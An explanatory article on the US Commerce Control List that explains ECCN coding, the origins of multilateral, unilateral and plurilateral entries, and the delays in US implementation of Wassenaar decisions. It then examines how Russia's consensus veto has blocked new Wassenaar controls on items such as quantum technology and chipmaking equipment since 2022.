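# Multilateral and unilateral entries on the US Commerce Control List

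## What the Commerce Control List is and where its entries come from

The Commerce Control List (CCL) is the US government's list of goods, software and technology that exporters may need a license to send abroad. Its items are typically "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian uses and uses in warfare, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The list includes machine tools, lasers, marine equipment, certain toxins and stun guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the list and publishes it in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most arms fall under a separate list, the US Munitions List, which the State Department runs.

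Congress gave these controls their present legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which includes a finding that multilateral controls work best. In a briefing for Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Casey (2023) gives the two usual reasons. A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country, and American firms lose sales if their foreign competitors can still sell it. An American exporter faces the same license requirement whether dozens of governments agreed on the entry or BIS wrote it alone, but a rival firm in Japan or the Netherlands may need no license for an item that only the United States controls.

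### From a description to a license requirement

Each entry on the list has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories that run from 0 (nuclear and miscellaneous items) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). The A stands for equipment and components. The other letters are B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how to make or use a product. The last three digits indicate the type of control. The entry then gives the reasons for control, the exceptions that may allow export without a license, and a technical description, often with numerical thresholds.

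The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the part of the EAR that explains the list, works through an example in which an exporter ships $10,000 worth of an item under an invented entry, 2A000, to Chad. The exporter first matches the item to a paragraph of the entry, here paragraph .a. The entry lists three reasons for control. National security and anti-terrorism apply to the whole entry, but nuclear nonproliferation applies only to paragraph .b and so doesn't affect this item. The exporter then checks the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control, where an X means that a license is required. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column. Because one X is enough, the shipment needs a license unless an exception applies. The exception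 for low-value shipments doesn't, because its limit for this entry is $5,000. A second exception, for shipments to a broad group of countries, may apply if the shipment meets its conditions.

Whether an export needs a license therefore depends as much on the destination as on the item. In the March 2026 version of the chart, China has an X in 12 of the 16 columns, Germany in 4 and Australia in 1. Some entries set their own license requirements instead of using the chart. Entry 0A503 in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, covers stun guns and shock batons and requires a license for every destination except Canada.

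If an item is subject to the EAR but no entry describes it, it is "EAR99". Most EAR99 items need no license for most destinations. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* explains that BIS can refuse the export of an unlisted commodity that is going to a military use or to an organization involved in weapons proliferation. Those controls on uses and users operate alongside the list, so the question of where an entry came from does not apply to them.

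### The four regimes

BIS takes many of its descriptions from lists that supplier states have agreed on in four informal groups, the multilateral export control regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods and technologies, including electronics and computers. It succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. The Missile Technology Control Regime, with 35 members, covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with the parts and materials for making them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, has 48 members and covers nuclear material and equipment, as well as dual-use goods that could serve a nuclear weapons program. The Australia Group, whose members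 are 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026), covers goods that could serve a chemical or biological weapons program.

Russia belongs to all of these except the Australia Group, while China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China applied to the other three in the 2000s, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that the applications stalled over members' worries about Chinese proliferation, and that China's own interest then faded. Membership matters because all four regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block an addition to a list. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, pointed out in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that the Australia Group is the only regime with neither Russia nor China in it. He said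 this is why it is the only one to have made material additions in recent years, such as peptide synthesizers, marine toxins and the nerve agents called novichoks.

A regime's list has no legal force of its own. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's survey of their work in 2022, describes the lists and guidelines as politically binding. Each state implements them through national law, which in the United States means amending the CCL for dual-use items. Governments also keep the decision on individual sales. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about US national security controls, for which members share a list of items but the US government chooses the countries to which the controls apply. Two members with identical list entries for a machine tool can therefore reach different decisions on the same sale.

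A regime listing gives a control wider reach, because a growing number of states outside the regimes use the same lists. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of Wassenaar's secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, counted 45 non-member countries with which the arrangement holds regular discussions. A control on an item that BIS lists alone starts without that reach.

### Multilateral, unilateral and plurilateral entries

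A *multilateral* entry on the CCL implements an item on a regime's agreed list. One example is 2B001, which covers high-precision machine tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), which brought a year of Wassenaar decisions into US law, revised 2B001 and 49 other ECCNs.

A *unilateral* entry matches no item on a regime's list. Entry 2B991 also concerns machine tools. It covers numerically controlled machines that other entries leave out, and BIS cites it as an example of a control that the United States maintains for its own anti-terrorism reasons. A manufacturer can have one model under 2B001, whose items dozens of governments control, and a less precise model under 2B991.

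A *plurilateral* control is one that several like-minded states adopt in similar form without a regime decision. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave these controls their own place on the list in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule on semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items. The law firm Covington's account of the rule, *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), describes a framework for controls that the United States and its allies adopt outside the regimes. The Federal Register text (2024) lists eleven ECCNs for quantum items, including 4A906 for quantum computers.

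The meanings of these terms have shifted over time, which can confuse readers of older documents. CoCom had "multilateral" in its full name but was a closed group of allies that targeted named adversaries. Casey observes that specialists would now call it plurilateral, a term that commentators borrowed from trade negotiations. The labels also describe what governments have done about an item, not the item itself. A unilateral entry can become plurilateral when allies copy it, or multilateral when a regime adopts it, without BIS changing the technical description.

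An entry's ECCN often indicates its origin. The number ranges and reasons for control below come from the Bureau's guide, and the last column adds the usual origin.

| Last three digits | Main reasons for control | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| 000–099 | National security | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| 100–199 | Missile technology | Missile Technology Control Regime |
| 200–299 | Nuclear nonproliferation | Nuclear Suppliers Group, but unilateral in the 290s |
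| 300–399 | Chemical and biological weapons | Australia Group |
| 500–599 | Firearms, spacecraft and others | Varies |
| 600–699 | Military items | Wassenaar's munitions list or the US Munitions List |
| 900–979 | National security and regional stability | Plurilateral |
| 980–989 | Crime control, short supply | Unilateral |
| 990–999 | Anti-terrorism, regional stability, UN sanctions | Mostly unilateral |

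The stated reason for control is a second clue. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that national security controls rest on a common multilateral list, while the United States controls items on its own for anti-terrorism, regional stability and crime control. Both clues can mislead. Entry 3A090, for advanced AI chips, has a number in the national security range, which normally indicates a Wassenaar control. But the United States adopted it alone, in the rule of October 7, 2022 that *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later revised. In this case the reason for control, regional stability, is the better guide. The quantum entries carry national security as a reason although no regime adopted them, and only their 900-range numbers show this. Numbers also follow an order of precedence, so an item that BIS controls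 for both national security and missile reasons gets a number from the national security range, and the number does not show its missile-regime origin. When the origin matters, it is safer to compare the entry with the regime's published list or to consult Part 742 of the EAR, where BIS describes any regime behind a given control.

Some entries come from a purely domestic decision, when the government moves an item from the State Department's list to the Commerce list. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced such a move for certain firearm silencers, effective November 20. Such a transfer changes which department issues the license, and the item may or may not also appear on a multilateral regime's list.

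### How much of the list comes from the regimes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) put the Commerce Control List at approximately 500 Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), although a single entry can run to pages and cover many products.

The best evidence for the share of entries that comes from the regimes is an old count. The National Academies' *Commerce Control List Overlap with Multilateral Agreements*, an appendix to a 2009 report, compared the 499 entries on the November 2007 list with the lists of the four regimes and the European Union. It found that 141 entries, or 28 percent, appeared only on the American list, while the other 72 percent overlapped with at least one other list. Missile Technology Control Regime items matched 172 entries, Wassenaar's dual-use items 146, nuclear items 127, Wassenaar's munitions items 53 and Australia Group items 25, with some entries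 matching more than one of these categories.

That supports, with some caution, the statement that most entries have a multilateral origin. The count treats an entry as shared if it overlaps with another list, so it does not show how far the US text went beyond the common one. It also gives narrow and broad entries equal weight and ignores the value of trade. Because it predates the AI chip entries and the plurilateral series, the 72 percent figure does not estimate today's share. Still, the majority was large. If every multilateral entry from 2007 had stayed in place, BIS would have needed to add more than 200 unilateral entries to overturn it.

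The share of entries exclusive to the American list also varied widely between categories. It was only 4 of 40 in navigation and avionics and 14 of 46 in electronics, but 11 of 19 in computers, fifteen years before the AI chip rules. Anti-terrorism controls are probably part of the explanation. According to *Basis of CCL Controls*, a 2008 BIS reference document, items once under national security controls could stay on the list unilaterally for anti-terrorism reasons. Computers age quickly, and a machine that no longer justified an international control could still need an American license for a destination such as Iran or Syria.

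## How a regime decision becomes an entry on the US list

The Wassenaar Arrangement revises its control lists once a year, and BIS then writes the changes into the CCL. A revision begins when a participating state drafts a proposal to add, delete or reword an item. Specialists from the member governments negotiate the proposals over the year in an Experts Group. The plenary of all 42 states normally meets in December and decides by consensus, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia has reportedly used the consensus rule to block new controls since 2022.

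After the plenary, the Wassenaar Arrangement publishes its new lists with a summary of the changes. The changes have no common starting date, and the arrangement's *Control Lists* page refers exporters to their national authorities for this information. Members have agreed only to act as soon as possible, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2021) main rule on the 2019 decisions.

The US numbering follows Wassenaar's closely. For example, Wassenaar's item 9.E.3.a.11, on turbine fan blades, is 9E003.a.11 on the CCL. BIS adds the reasons for control, the Country Chart columns and any license exceptions, all of which belong to US law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts changes to the CCL from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments, so they can take effect on the day BIS publishes them.

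A rule that implements Wassenaar decisions can also contain purely American changes. In the March 2021 rule, BIS reduced paperwork for exporters of encryption products by ending some of their reporting requirements. It also deleted what it called a unilateral definition from 1A006, the entry on bomb disposal equipment, because Wassenaar had adopted a definition of the same term. An entry can therefore be multilateral even if some of its wording is American.

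### Which items qualify

Wassenaar's test for dual-use items is older than the arrangement itself. Governments approved the first version in 1994, while they were still negotiating over what they called the New Forum, and later amended it twice. The text is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). An item should be a major or key element for the "indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities". Members should also evaluate it against four further criteria:

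- whether the item is available from countries outside the arrangement
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case Wassenaar should not normally list it as well

The text sets no weights or cut-offs, so the reasons that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives for particular changes are a better guide to how members apply it. Foreign availability has led them to loosen controls. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) took fluorinated silicone fluids off the list, making them EAR99, because market research showed that countries outside the arrangement had learned to make them over the previous two decades. A year later members raised the power limit for one class of green laser from 50 to 80 watts. BIS's *Implementation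 of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) cites rising industrial demand and adds that several Chinese companies already made such lasers in that range.

Computer technology was hard to control effectively. Wassenaar measures computer performance in weighted teraflops, an adjusted count of trillions of calculations per second. By 2022, manufacturers could link up to eight of the newest processors without any extra know-how and would soon exceed the 15-teraflop threshold for controlled technology, so members raised it to 24. In 2019, members changed the item on fan blades because it needed a clearer specification. It had covered "hollow" blades without defining the word, and after engineers began filling blades with metal foams and honeycombs, it was no longer clear which ones the control covered.

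Two stricter tiers sit above the basic list. The Sensitive List covers items directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities, where wider access would significantly undermine the arrangement's aims. Its subset, the Very Sensitive List, covers items essential to the most advanced capabilities, such as stealth materials and advanced radar. Members report transactions in these items to one another. In December 2022 they removed high-performance computer technology and software from the Sensitive List. Two months earlier, the United States had adopted its own controls on advanced AI chips. The two measures covered different items, but they moved computing controls in opposite directions.

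### What agreement leaves to each government

Wassenaar members commit to controlling listed items, but not to refusing them to anyone in particular. The arrangement's non-binding licensing guidelines of 2006 allow a government to issue a general license, which covers exports of unlimited quantities to a group of countries, if it considers this consistent with the arrangement's purposes. Members have promised "extreme vigilance" for very sensitive items, but each applies its own conditions and criteria. According to NTI, the arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no formal means of enforcing compliance.

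Wassenaar members can license the same item differently and still keep to the agreement. If an Israeli company wanted to buy wafers of gallium oxide, a semiconductor material that Wassenaar listed in 2021, an American supplier would need a license unless an exception applied. The lawyers Rapa and Thomas name Israel and China among the destinations for which BIS requires one. Another member could cover the same sale with a general license, so its supplier would not have to apply.

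Members also kept the right to control more than the common list requires. In a 2003 statement on unlisted dual-use items, they promised to require authorization for exports intended for a military end-use in a country under a binding UN arms embargo, when the government tells the exporter of that use. Each state defines "military end-use" for itself. In the same statement, members reserved the right to restrict exports for other public policy reasons, taking the arrangement's objectives into account. A unilateral US entry is therefore compatible with membership, but it does not bind other members.

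CoCom, by contrast, had 17 members, a shared adversary and a staff of about 30 in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. Any member could veto a change to its lists. More importantly, a member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive listed items to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and a single refusal could stop the sale. This let Washington block a French or Japanese export without any law that applied to the French or Japanese company.

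This system lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In 1992 CoCom's members set up a forum with their former targets to relax the restrictions step by step. The American and Russian presidents agreed in Vancouver in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. Negotiations on a successor began that November. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, but its members kept applying their restrictions until they agreed on a replacement. They founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995 with Russia as a participant. A veto over individual sales would have given Moscow a say in American exports, and the West Europeans had little reason to let Washington veto their trade once the common threat was gone. Casey records that some members of Congress were soon dissatisfied and doubted that the new arrangement could coordinate controls aimed at particular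 countries.

NTI's profile describes the change as the end of the veto over list revisions, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that Wassenaar decides by consensus. Members kept the veto over additions to the list but gave up the veto over each other's sales, and with it any shared decision about which countries to deny. Evans's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), identifies three assumptions behind international export controls, namely that governments can know whom to direct them against, can control transfers of technology and can define the items. Wassenaar's selection criteria deal with the second and third. CoCom had already settled whom to direct controls against, while Wassenaar largely leaves that to each member.

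### The decisions of December 2021

The Wassenaar plenary of December 2021 agreed on new controls for four technologies, along with a longer list of revisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the four into US law first, on August 15, 2022, through *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Section 1758 of the 2018 Act covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. BIS concluded that the four met this standard and should not wait for the other revisions. The controls were still multilateral despite the Section 1758 label, because Wassenaar members had already agreed on all four.

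Two of the four are gallium oxide and diamond substrates, the base layers on which manufacturers build electronic devices. The CCL already covered gallium nitride and silicon carbide, the leading materials for high-power and microwave devices. BIS expects devices made from gallium oxide or diamond to tolerate higher voltages and temperatures, and sees strong potential for military use. It added the two materials to three existing entries, 3C001, 3C005 and 3C006. It also added a paragraph to 3E003 covering know-how for making gallium oxide substrates. That entry already covered the equivalent know-how for diamond.

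The third technology is software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current, and in this design it surrounds the channel that the current flows through. This gives the gate better control at very small sizes, and BIS calls the approach key to making chips at 3 nanometers and below. A designer describes a circuit as flows of data and logical operations, and the software turns this description step by step into a layout file. A factory uses that file to make the masks that print the chip. New entry 3D006 covers software "specially designed" for developing gate-all-around chips, if it is also specially designed either to carry out the whole conversion from description to layout or to optimize power or timing.

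The 42 Wassenaar states had agreed on that wording, but it was difficult to apply. Design software comes in modules, and vendors distinguish it by what it can do, not by the kind of transistor it is used to design. BIS acknowledged that exporters and officials might struggle to tell whether a product was specially designed for gate-all-around circuits, partly because the answer could depend on proprietary information. Its industry advisory committees recommended a consultation, so BIS took comments for 30 days and delayed the entry until October 14, 2022. It asked which features were particularly suited to such circuits and said that the answers might inform later US proposals to Wassenaar. The Wassenaar decision covered only the software. BIS listed technology for making gate-all-around transistors in 2024, without a regime decision.

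Pressure gain combustion, the fourth technology, burns fuel in a gas turbine so that pressure rises across the combustion chamber instead of falling. It could make an engine more than 10 percent more efficient and also more compact, which would let a military aircraft stay in the air longer. BIS knew of no engine in production that used it, so the new control, a paragraph of 9E003, covers only the know-how for developing and producing such combustors. The State Department's US Munitions List already included military engines and rockets with this kind of combustion.

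BIS also decided how strictly to license each item. Although Wassenaar's lists did not require a split, BIS placed the substrates and the design software under national security column 2 of the Country Chart, and the know-how for substrates and combustors under column 1, which requires a license for more countries.

The remaining decisions followed on February 24, 2023, in a rule that revised 16 entries and deleted one. Many of the changes were corrections or relaxations. Members had released the silicone fluids and dropped a control, unchanged since 1996, on process data for techniques that manufacturers now used for golf clubs and cars. They had also raised the general threshold for computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, which they considered enough for a few years' growth. That change had to wait until March 14 because a 1997 law requires the executive branch to report to Congress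 60 days before it raises the computer threshold for certain countries.

Because of this order, new restrictions took effect about six months before most of the relief. From the plenary until February 2023, American companies needed a license for some exports of silicone fluids that Wassenaar had agreed to stop controlling. The US control on those fluids was in effect unilateral for those 14 months, although BIS had never decided to impose a unilateral control.

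### How long the United States takes

BIS has said that prompt implementation lets American firms compete on equal terms with firms in other participating states. It has not always been prompt, as the table shows. Members canceled their 2020 meetings because of the pandemic and kept the 2019 lists in force, so BIS had no 2020 decisions to implement.

| Plenary | US rule | Approximate lag | Content |
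|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | October 2020 | 10 months | Some new controls on emerging technologies |
| December 2019 | March 29, 2021 | 16 months | Remaining decisions |
| December 2021 | August 15, 2022 | 8 months | Substrates and pressure gain combustion (design software after 10 months) |
| December 2021 | February 24, 2023 | 14 months | Remaining decisions |
| December 2022 | October 18, 2023 | 10 months | That year's decisions |
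| November 2023 | Pending in September 2025 | More than 21 months | That year's decisions |
| December 2024 | None known | – | – |
| December 2025 | None known | – | – |

Public consultation cannot explain most of these delays, since the law does not require it, but it did matter in the slowest case. In 2013 Wassenaar agreed to control certain "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic. When BIS proposed a US version in 2015, industry and Congress strongly opposed it, as Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* recounts. The government conceded in 2016 that it would have to renegotiate the text with the other members. The eventual rule, BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the agreement.

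Changes agreed in other regimes can also face long delays. In December 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted changes that the Missile Technology Control Regime had agreed between March 2018 and October 2021 (*Export Administration Regulations for Missile Technology Items*, 2023). The oldest had waited more than five years.

The 2023 Wassenaar decisions have also taken unusually long to implement. A final rule to implement them was on the government's regulatory agenda in July 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). It was still on the agenda 14 months later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). It is unclear whether BIS has published the rule since, and the status of any rules for the 2024 and 2025 decisions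 is also unclear.

The European Union has come closer to updating its list every year. The European Commission adopted the 2024 decisions on September 8, 2025 (Helder, 2025, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*). The next EU update, with the 2025 decisions, took effect on November 20, 2026, less than a year after the plenary. It relaxed several thresholds for industrial goods (National Law Review, 2026, *EU export control list update*). Where BIS has not yet made the same change, an American exporter may need a license for a product that a European competitor can sell without one.

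## How Russia's veto has limited new Wassenaar controls since 2022

Washington is slow to implement changes that Wassenaar members have agreed on, but members have also failed to agree on some proposals since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia is a member, and the arrangement's consensus rule lets any member block a decision. Members have still revised their control lists every year since the invasion, but they have not agreed on controls for quantum computers or advanced chipmaking equipment, a failure that Western governments blame on Russia.

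### How one member stops a decision

A single sentence in the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires members to make all decisions by consensus. The text provides no majority vote and no way to override an objection, so if one state objects to a proposed list change, the existing wording stays in force. The sponsor can then revise the proposal, bring it back another year or drop it.

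The consensus rule favors the existing list. Russia can block a new item, but it needs the agreement of the other 41 members to remove an old one. The United States could likewise block a relaxation that every other member wanted.

Members also need consensus to choose the next plenary chair, adopt the annual budget and admit new members, so in principle one state could leave the arrangement without a chair or money. The rule caused trouble as early as the first plenary, in April 1996. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the founders could not agree on every issue, so they suspended the meeting and finished it in July.

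An objection can hold up a membership application for years. No state has joined since India in 2017, and every chair's statement from 2022 to 2025 reports that members reviewed the progress of current applications. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* identifies Russia as the country blocking Montenegro. The European Commission wrote that one participating country had blocked Albania's accession, but did not name it.

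A plenary statement on behalf of all members would also need consensus, but the Wassenaar chair issues the statement alone. Brockmann gives this as the reason the arrangement could report on its 2022 plenary in the usual way, while the missile and nuclear regimes could not agree on a joint text. Outsiders therefore cannot take a routine statement as evidence that the meeting went smoothly.

The other members cannot remove Russia either. The *Initial Elements* explain how a state joins but contain no procedure for expelling or suspending one. Members have amended the text several times and could add such a procedure, but only with Russia's consent. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia was unlikely to vote for its own removal or to leave. The other members can still coordinate without Russia, an idea some supporters call "Wassenaar minus one".

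### What members agreed on from 2020 to 2026

The table summarizes each year's changes. From 2022 on, it follows the chairs' statements, which give examples and not complete lists.

| Year | Meeting | New controls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Canceled | None | None |
| 2021 | Probably no formal plenary; decisions in December | Gallium oxide and diamond substrates, gate-all-around design software, pressure gain combustion | Higher computer threshold, release of silicone fluids |
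| 2022 | November 30–December 1 | Supersonic flight technology, rim-driven submarine motors | Updates on computers, lasers, submunitions and satellite jamming |
| 2023 | November 30 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Clarifications on sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption |
| 2024 | December 4–5 | Sub-orbital spacecraft, technology for producing metal alloy powders | Clarifications on directed energy weapons and semiconductor substrates |
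| 2025 | December 3–4 | None in the chair's statement | Updates on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites; removal of some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems |
| 2026 | Due in December | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Sources disagree about whether the Wassenaar Arrangement held a plenary in 2021. BIS attributes that year's decisions to a plenary in December 2021. But the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) calls the 2022 plenary the first since 2019 and attributes the gap to the pandemic. Bromley's *Overview*, a summary of 2021 for SIPRI, likewise says that only the missile and nuclear regimes held plenaries that year. The chairs' numbering also suggests that there was no Wassenaar plenary in 2020 or 2021. They count the 2022 meeting as the twenty-sixth, and two plenaries in 1996 plus one a year from 1997 to 2019 make 25.

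The Wassenaar lists did change in 2021. Bromley records small amendments that year, and WorldECR's *EU publishes list of amendments to Annex 1 of export control regulation* (2022) quotes an EU notice that cites a Wassenaar list dated December 2021. Most likely, members approved the changes that month without a formal plenary, and BIS kept its usual label for the annual decisions. It is unclear how members approved the changes.

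Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia must have accepted those changes, including the control on software for designing the most advanced chips. It did so two months before the invasion, which suggests that its later objections had more to do with the war than with a settled opposition to such controls.

The 2022 plenary met nine months into the war. Members had submitted 105 proposals that year, according to Brockmann. They adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and on certain electric motors that drive submarines. They also kept three earlier controls, on sub-orbital craft, digital investigation tools and technology for the lawful interception of communications, by removing notes that had made them provisional. Members agreed on a new head of secretariat, György Molnár of Hungary, which required the consent of both Russia and Ukraine. They left open several proposals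 on emerging technologies, including quantum technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and drone jamming.

India chaired the 2023 plenary. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports new controls on equipment used to produce certain electronic components, along with an update on high-performance electronic equipment. Members did not agree on the main emerging technologies, which they had been discussing for several years.

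Members made some progress on one of the open subjects a year later. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announces a control on technology for producing metal alloy powders, the raw material for high-performance additive manufacturing. Members also added sub-orbital spacecraft and their components to the arrangement's Munitions List. BIS had issued its own plurilateral controls on additive manufacturing items three months earlier, so controls in the same broad field were advancing both inside and outside the regime.

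The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) is the first since Russia's invasion of Ukraine to mention no new control. It reports updates to entries on imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes, paragliders and lasers, including types of laser common in the automotive, shipbuilding and aerospace industries. Wassenaar members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from the list because they no longer considered them militarily significant. The statement may have left out a small new control, but the chairs of the three previous plenaries had each put new controls first among the list changes.

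South Korea took over as chair for 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December, and no statement on its outcome had appeared by December 5.

### How outsiders know that Russia blocked proposals

Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, and the chairs' statements cover only what members agreed on. Accounts of blocked proposals therefore come from officials, and from researchers and journalists who cite those officials.

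In the most specific account, which covers the events of 2023, Brockmann and Lauriane Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked US proposals to control certain quantum technologies. They cite a public conversation with Alan Estevez, the under secretary who then headed BIS, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington. Estevez was in a position to know what happened to American proposals, but he was not a disinterested witness. Brockmann and Héau also cite the conversation as an example of American calls to replace or supplement the arrangement.

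The evidence on chipmaking equipment is less direct. In March 2023, the Dutch trade minister announced national controls on advanced equipment and said the Netherlands would propose similar ones to Wassenaar. The minister said that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal, but members had not yet considered it.

In May 2024, EU ministers committed to finding a way to adopt controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) takes the quotation from Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, who welcomed the commitment. The wording implies that the other Wassenaar members had already agreed on the substance and that Russia was the only holdout. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral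 agreements* (2025) describes an October 2025 briefing from the European Parliament's research service, which listed technologies that the EU added to its own control list after Russia had blocked Wassenaar controls on them. They included quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits.

These accounts are not fully independent. The National Law Review notes that the European Commission's January 2024 white paper itself referred to reports of Russian blocking. All the accounts also come from governments that oppose Russia over Ukraine, or from people who rely on those governments. Still, many of those governments took part in the Wassenaar discussions. The 42 participating states include 26 of the 27 EU members, all except Cyprus.

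The EU's conduct also supports the accusation. In May 2025 its member states confirmed commitments to control several of the disputed items, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, which they then added to the EU list. The 26 member states that belong to Wassenaar are unlikely to have opposed the same controls there. The United States reportedly sponsored the quantum proposals. That leaves at most 15 possible objectors to those proposals, and Russia is the only one named in any of these accounts.

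SIPRI's wording has become firmer. Its researchers wrote that Russia "reportedly" blocked the quantum proposals of 2023. The edition of SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* covering 2025 says without qualification that a Russian veto prevented consensus on several additions. It is reasonable to accept that Russia blocked some important proposals. The number and exact wording of the proposals remain confidential, as does whether Russia rejected them outright or kept asking for more discussion.

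### Russia's reasons

Russia's own account is available mainly from secondhand sources. According to an analysis that WorldECR reported in 2024, Russia regards membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement (WA) as a way to maintain its international status and "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", and reserves the right to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

The founding text, the *Initial Elements*, gives that position some support. In it, members promised not to aim the arrangement at any particular country or bloc, and not to obstruct genuine civil trade. Russia could argue that a control Western governments intend to use against it or China breaks the first promise. A footnote also records that Russia, France and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as a reference list for selecting goods, which is a looser reading than a commitment to control every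 item on it.

In 2022, Russia also gained a practical reason to resist longer lists. As Brockmann describes, the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine chose which dual-use goods to deny Russia partly based on the regimes' lists. If Russia agreed to add an item to Wassenaar's list, it could lose the ability to buy that item.

This motive explains Russia's refusals better than its approvals. Russia agreed to new controls on submarine motors, equipment for making electronic components and metal powder technology, all of which could in principle support sanctions. Perhaps Russia judged those controls harmless or useful to itself, or saw some benefit in keeping the arrangement going. The phrase about economic and security interests is broad enough to cover nearly any pattern of decisions, so it doesn't explain why Russia approved some controls and refused others.

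### Other obstacles to new controls

Some of the stalled proposals might have taken years in any case. Writing about 2022, Brockmann expected the talks on quantum technologies, additive manufacturing, communications interception and drone jamming to need more time regardless of the political situation. One difficulty is that members have to describe an item by its measurable features, and in a fast-moving field the description can be out of date before they agree on it. A US proposal on geospatial software also stalled. In June 2026, SIPRI still said that additions to the regimes' lists often took a long time to negotiate, even without a Russian veto.

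Russia may not always be alone in blocking decisions. Reviewing the regimes in 2023, Brockmann and Héau wrote that "one or a small number" of participating states were blocking the choice of chairs. But that remark concerns chairs, and the Commission's report on Albania concerns membership, so neither shows that a second country has blocked a list proposal. Any such country would have had little reason to say so publicly, since it could let Russia take the blame.

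The United States has also become less involved in Wassenaar's work. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contacts with foreign governments. The chair of the plenary at the end of that year reported no new controls. Reduced US involvement may have contributed, because proposals need experts to explain them and negotiate the wording. But one year is weak evidence, and Russia was still using its veto.

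### Which decisions still pass

The arrangement has continued to make decisions, although trade groups and commentators have described it as stalled and some call it paralyzed. "Paralyzed" is too strong, because members revised the control lists at four plenaries in a row, added new controls at three of them and appointed a new head of secretariat. They also agreed on chairs, with Italy, Japan and South Korea following India in that post even though all three had restricted exports to Russia. The secretariat seems to have remained funded, although any single member could refuse to approve its budget.

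Four kinds of change have continued to pass:

- clarifications of existing entries, such as those on sonar and encryption
- relaxations and removals, such as the release of underwater vision systems
- new controls on equipment with an obvious military use, such as submarine motors and sub-orbital spacecraft
- some narrow controls on manufacturing, such as the one on metal powder technology

Wassenaar members have reportedly failed to agree on new controls for quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2024) similarly found that the three regimes that include Russia had difficulty adopting new categories of control but could still make incremental updates and advance their technical discussions.

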